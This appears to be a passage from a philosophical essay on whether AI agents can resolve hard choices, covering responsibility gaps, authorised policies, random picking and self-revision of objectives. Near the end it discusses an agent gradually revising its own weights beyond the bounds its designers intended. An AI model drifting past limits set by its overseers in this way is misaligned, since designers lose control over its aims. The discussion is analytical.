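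Chang's position leaves some room for this objection. She says only that the relation between the options never justifies a coin toss, which she distinguishes from outside reasons for tossing one, such as saving time. When a car has half a second to act, saving time is a very strong reason. She and Wang may therefore disagree less about driving than about unhurried choices, such as between Lisbon and Barcelona, where he thinks tossing a coin is entirely appropriate.

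In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher questions whether people should always take these decisions back. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly responsible for it. He argues that people should sometimes welcome such gaps, though most writers want to close them. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients to save may suffer for it for years, and letting a machine choose could spare her that. This argument deserves serious consideration when the choice is unavoidable and nobody has a special right to make it, but it is much weaker when the affected people are entitled to an explanation from somebody.

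### Deciding in advance

People can also settle a type of choice once, with a rule, so that the agent doesn't need to ask about each case. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can do this for hard choices. Their argument concerns *normative powers*, which are abilities to create reasons or duties by an act of will. For example, someone who makes a promise gives herself a reason to keep it. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare a designer who programs a robot to favour one option with someone who tries to make a meeting's decision before the meeting. The designer can determine what the robot does, but it is unclear whether she has the authority to create a reason for the robot to do it.

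This is a good objection to an engineer who chooses the weights alone, but a weaker one to a body that already has the authority to make policy. When a transplant authority adopts a rate for trading urgency against distance, it is exercising its own power in advance, as legislatures routinely do. Laitinen and Sahlgren grant that a group exercises some kind of power when it sets a policy. An authorised policy seems to be enough for a question that recurs in much the same form, but it would not be enough for Sartre's student, whose choice was his alone.

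They also warn that a commitment can create new hard choices. For example, if the committee's enthusiasm for the first objective shifts the range of weights from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.7, A and C become a hard choice, although A was clearly better before. Narrowing the original range to 0.5–0.6 can't create new hard choices, because any two options that all the original weights ranked the same way keep that ranking.

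### Picking at random

Wang lists speed, low cost and perhaps fairness as advantages of random picking. Laitinen and Sahlgren also think the idea deserves a closer look. A robot could treat every option in a hard choice as good enough, toss a coin and carry on. They add that the robot must first be able to recognise hard choices, since it would often choose badly if it tossed a coin in easy cases.

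A designer still has to settle some details:

- **Which options to include.** If A, B and C are all available, the agent should draw between A and B only. C is incomparable with B, but A is better than C.
- **What odds to use.** The agent could give every remaining option an equal chance, or draw a weight from the permissible range and take the option that scores highest. Between A+ and B, the first method selects A+ half the time and the second about 65 per cent of the time.
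- **How to treat near-duplicates.** If the list has two almost identical trips to Lisbon and one to Barcelona, equal chances send the traveller to Lisbon two thirds of the time. Drawing a weight avoids this, but it never selects a balanced option like D.
- **When to draw again.** An agent that tosses a new coin at every offer can trade A+ for B and then B for A. It should keep to its first draw unless something changes the options. A public record of the draw would also prevent anyone from repeating it until they got the result they wanted.

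Random picking works well for small choices, such as the holiday, and for frequent choices where no single result matters much. It can also spread benefits between two groups when the same conflict between them recurs. A fixed rule is better if people need to predict what the agent will do.

Critics say that a coin toss is inappropriate for grave choices. Wang agrees in some cases, at least when a human is deciding, because randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. This reason might also apply to machines. But whoever decided to use a lottery is still accountable for that decision and for the options it included.

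Random picking is most defensible between people with competing claims, and least defensible when someone has to be able to justify the result. The importance of the choice also seems to be the wrong test for when to pick at random. If two patients have equally strong but different claims to a liver, a lottery gives each of them a chance, and many people would think it fair. It would be strange for the student to choose between his mother and the Free French by lottery, because the decision concerned what kind of person he would be. It would also be wrong for a judge to toss a coin, because judges owe the parties a reasoned decision.

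### Letting the agent resolve the choice

The remaining possibility is that the agent itself comes to prefer one of the options. Wang argues that an agent has not resolved the choice if it picks an option by tossing a coin, applying a single set of weights or ignoring all but one of its reward models. To resolve the choice, the agent has to form a preference through deliberation that changes the agent. The student, for example, would have changed his own priorities by deciding to fight.

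The *Resolution Problem* is that AI agents probably cannot resolve hard choices even if they can identify them. People can moderate their desires and reconsider their aims. Wang says no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a comparable way, though he relies on expert opinion and does not claim to prove it. He accepts that some systems modify their own reward models to a limited extent, including some that use *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how to learn. But people design the process that governs these changes, and it serves the designers' purposes, whereas he thinks human self-revision is not usually subject to any higher authority.

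This last contrast may set too high a standard. A hiring committee answers to its company and serves the company's purposes, yet it can resolve a hard choice by deciding what sort of colleague the company needs. If a committee can do this within limits that somebody else has set, such limits can't be what prevents a machine from doing it. Wang himself says that resolving a hard choice doesn't require full autonomy, because an agent needs to adjust its objectives only within certain bounds.

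A program could also easily produce the visible result by narrowing its own range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.52–0.6. It would then prefer A to B, even after a very small improvement to B, and use the new range in later cases. Wang would reply that the program has not deliberated, and he would be right if it chose the new range at random. If it had compared the results of past decisions and considered objections to each range, whether it had deliberated would be less clear and would depend on what deliberation requires beyond the right kind of process. Wang's conclusion is plausible for a driving planner, but he has not shown how far beyond such planners it extends.

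Wang is more concerned about whether anyone should build such agents. An agent that can revise its objectives may revise them in ways that people do not want. The size of this risk depends on how far the agent can revise them. If its weights stay between 0.4 and 0.6, it will never choose C over A, but if a series of small revisions moves a weight to 0.7, it will. A fixed outer limit would prevent this if the designer can state the limit and the agent can't alter it. Wang warns that moderate and unbounded revision may be very hard to distinguish.

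Even when revisions stay within the limits, an agent whose weight changes between trades is vulnerable to the money pump. Its decisions would also be harder to explain, because an auditor would have to know which objectives it had at the time.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots lack normative powers because they have no will or personal autonomy of the kind that others should respect. A robot can choose one option over another, but its choice doesn't create a reason as a human promise or commitment does. If Chang is right that people resolve hard choices by creating such reasons, robots can't resolve them.

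The objection is strongest when an agent acts for somebody else. If a travel program "commits" to Lisbon, the traveller has no more reason to go there than before. She gains a reason once the program buys her a nonrefundable ticket, but that reason comes from her money and the authority she gave the program, not from the program's will. The objection shows that a program's preference for Lisbon would not make the city any better for her, but it doesn't show that a machine could never form a preference of its own, which is all that resolving requires in Wang's sense.

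The best case for machine resolution involves decisions too urgent to refer to a person and too serious to settle by a coin flip. Suppose a rescue robot has lost contact with its operators and must choose which of two collapsed buildings to search first. Wang thinks such cases would give some reason to let an agent resolve the choice. He adds that if people ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, which most philosophers doubt they should, the agents would have to resolve those choices and not merely pick. But it is hard to see how resolving the choice would help the people under the rubble, since the operators could have given the robot a rule beforehand, and it would reach one of the buildings just as soon by following it.
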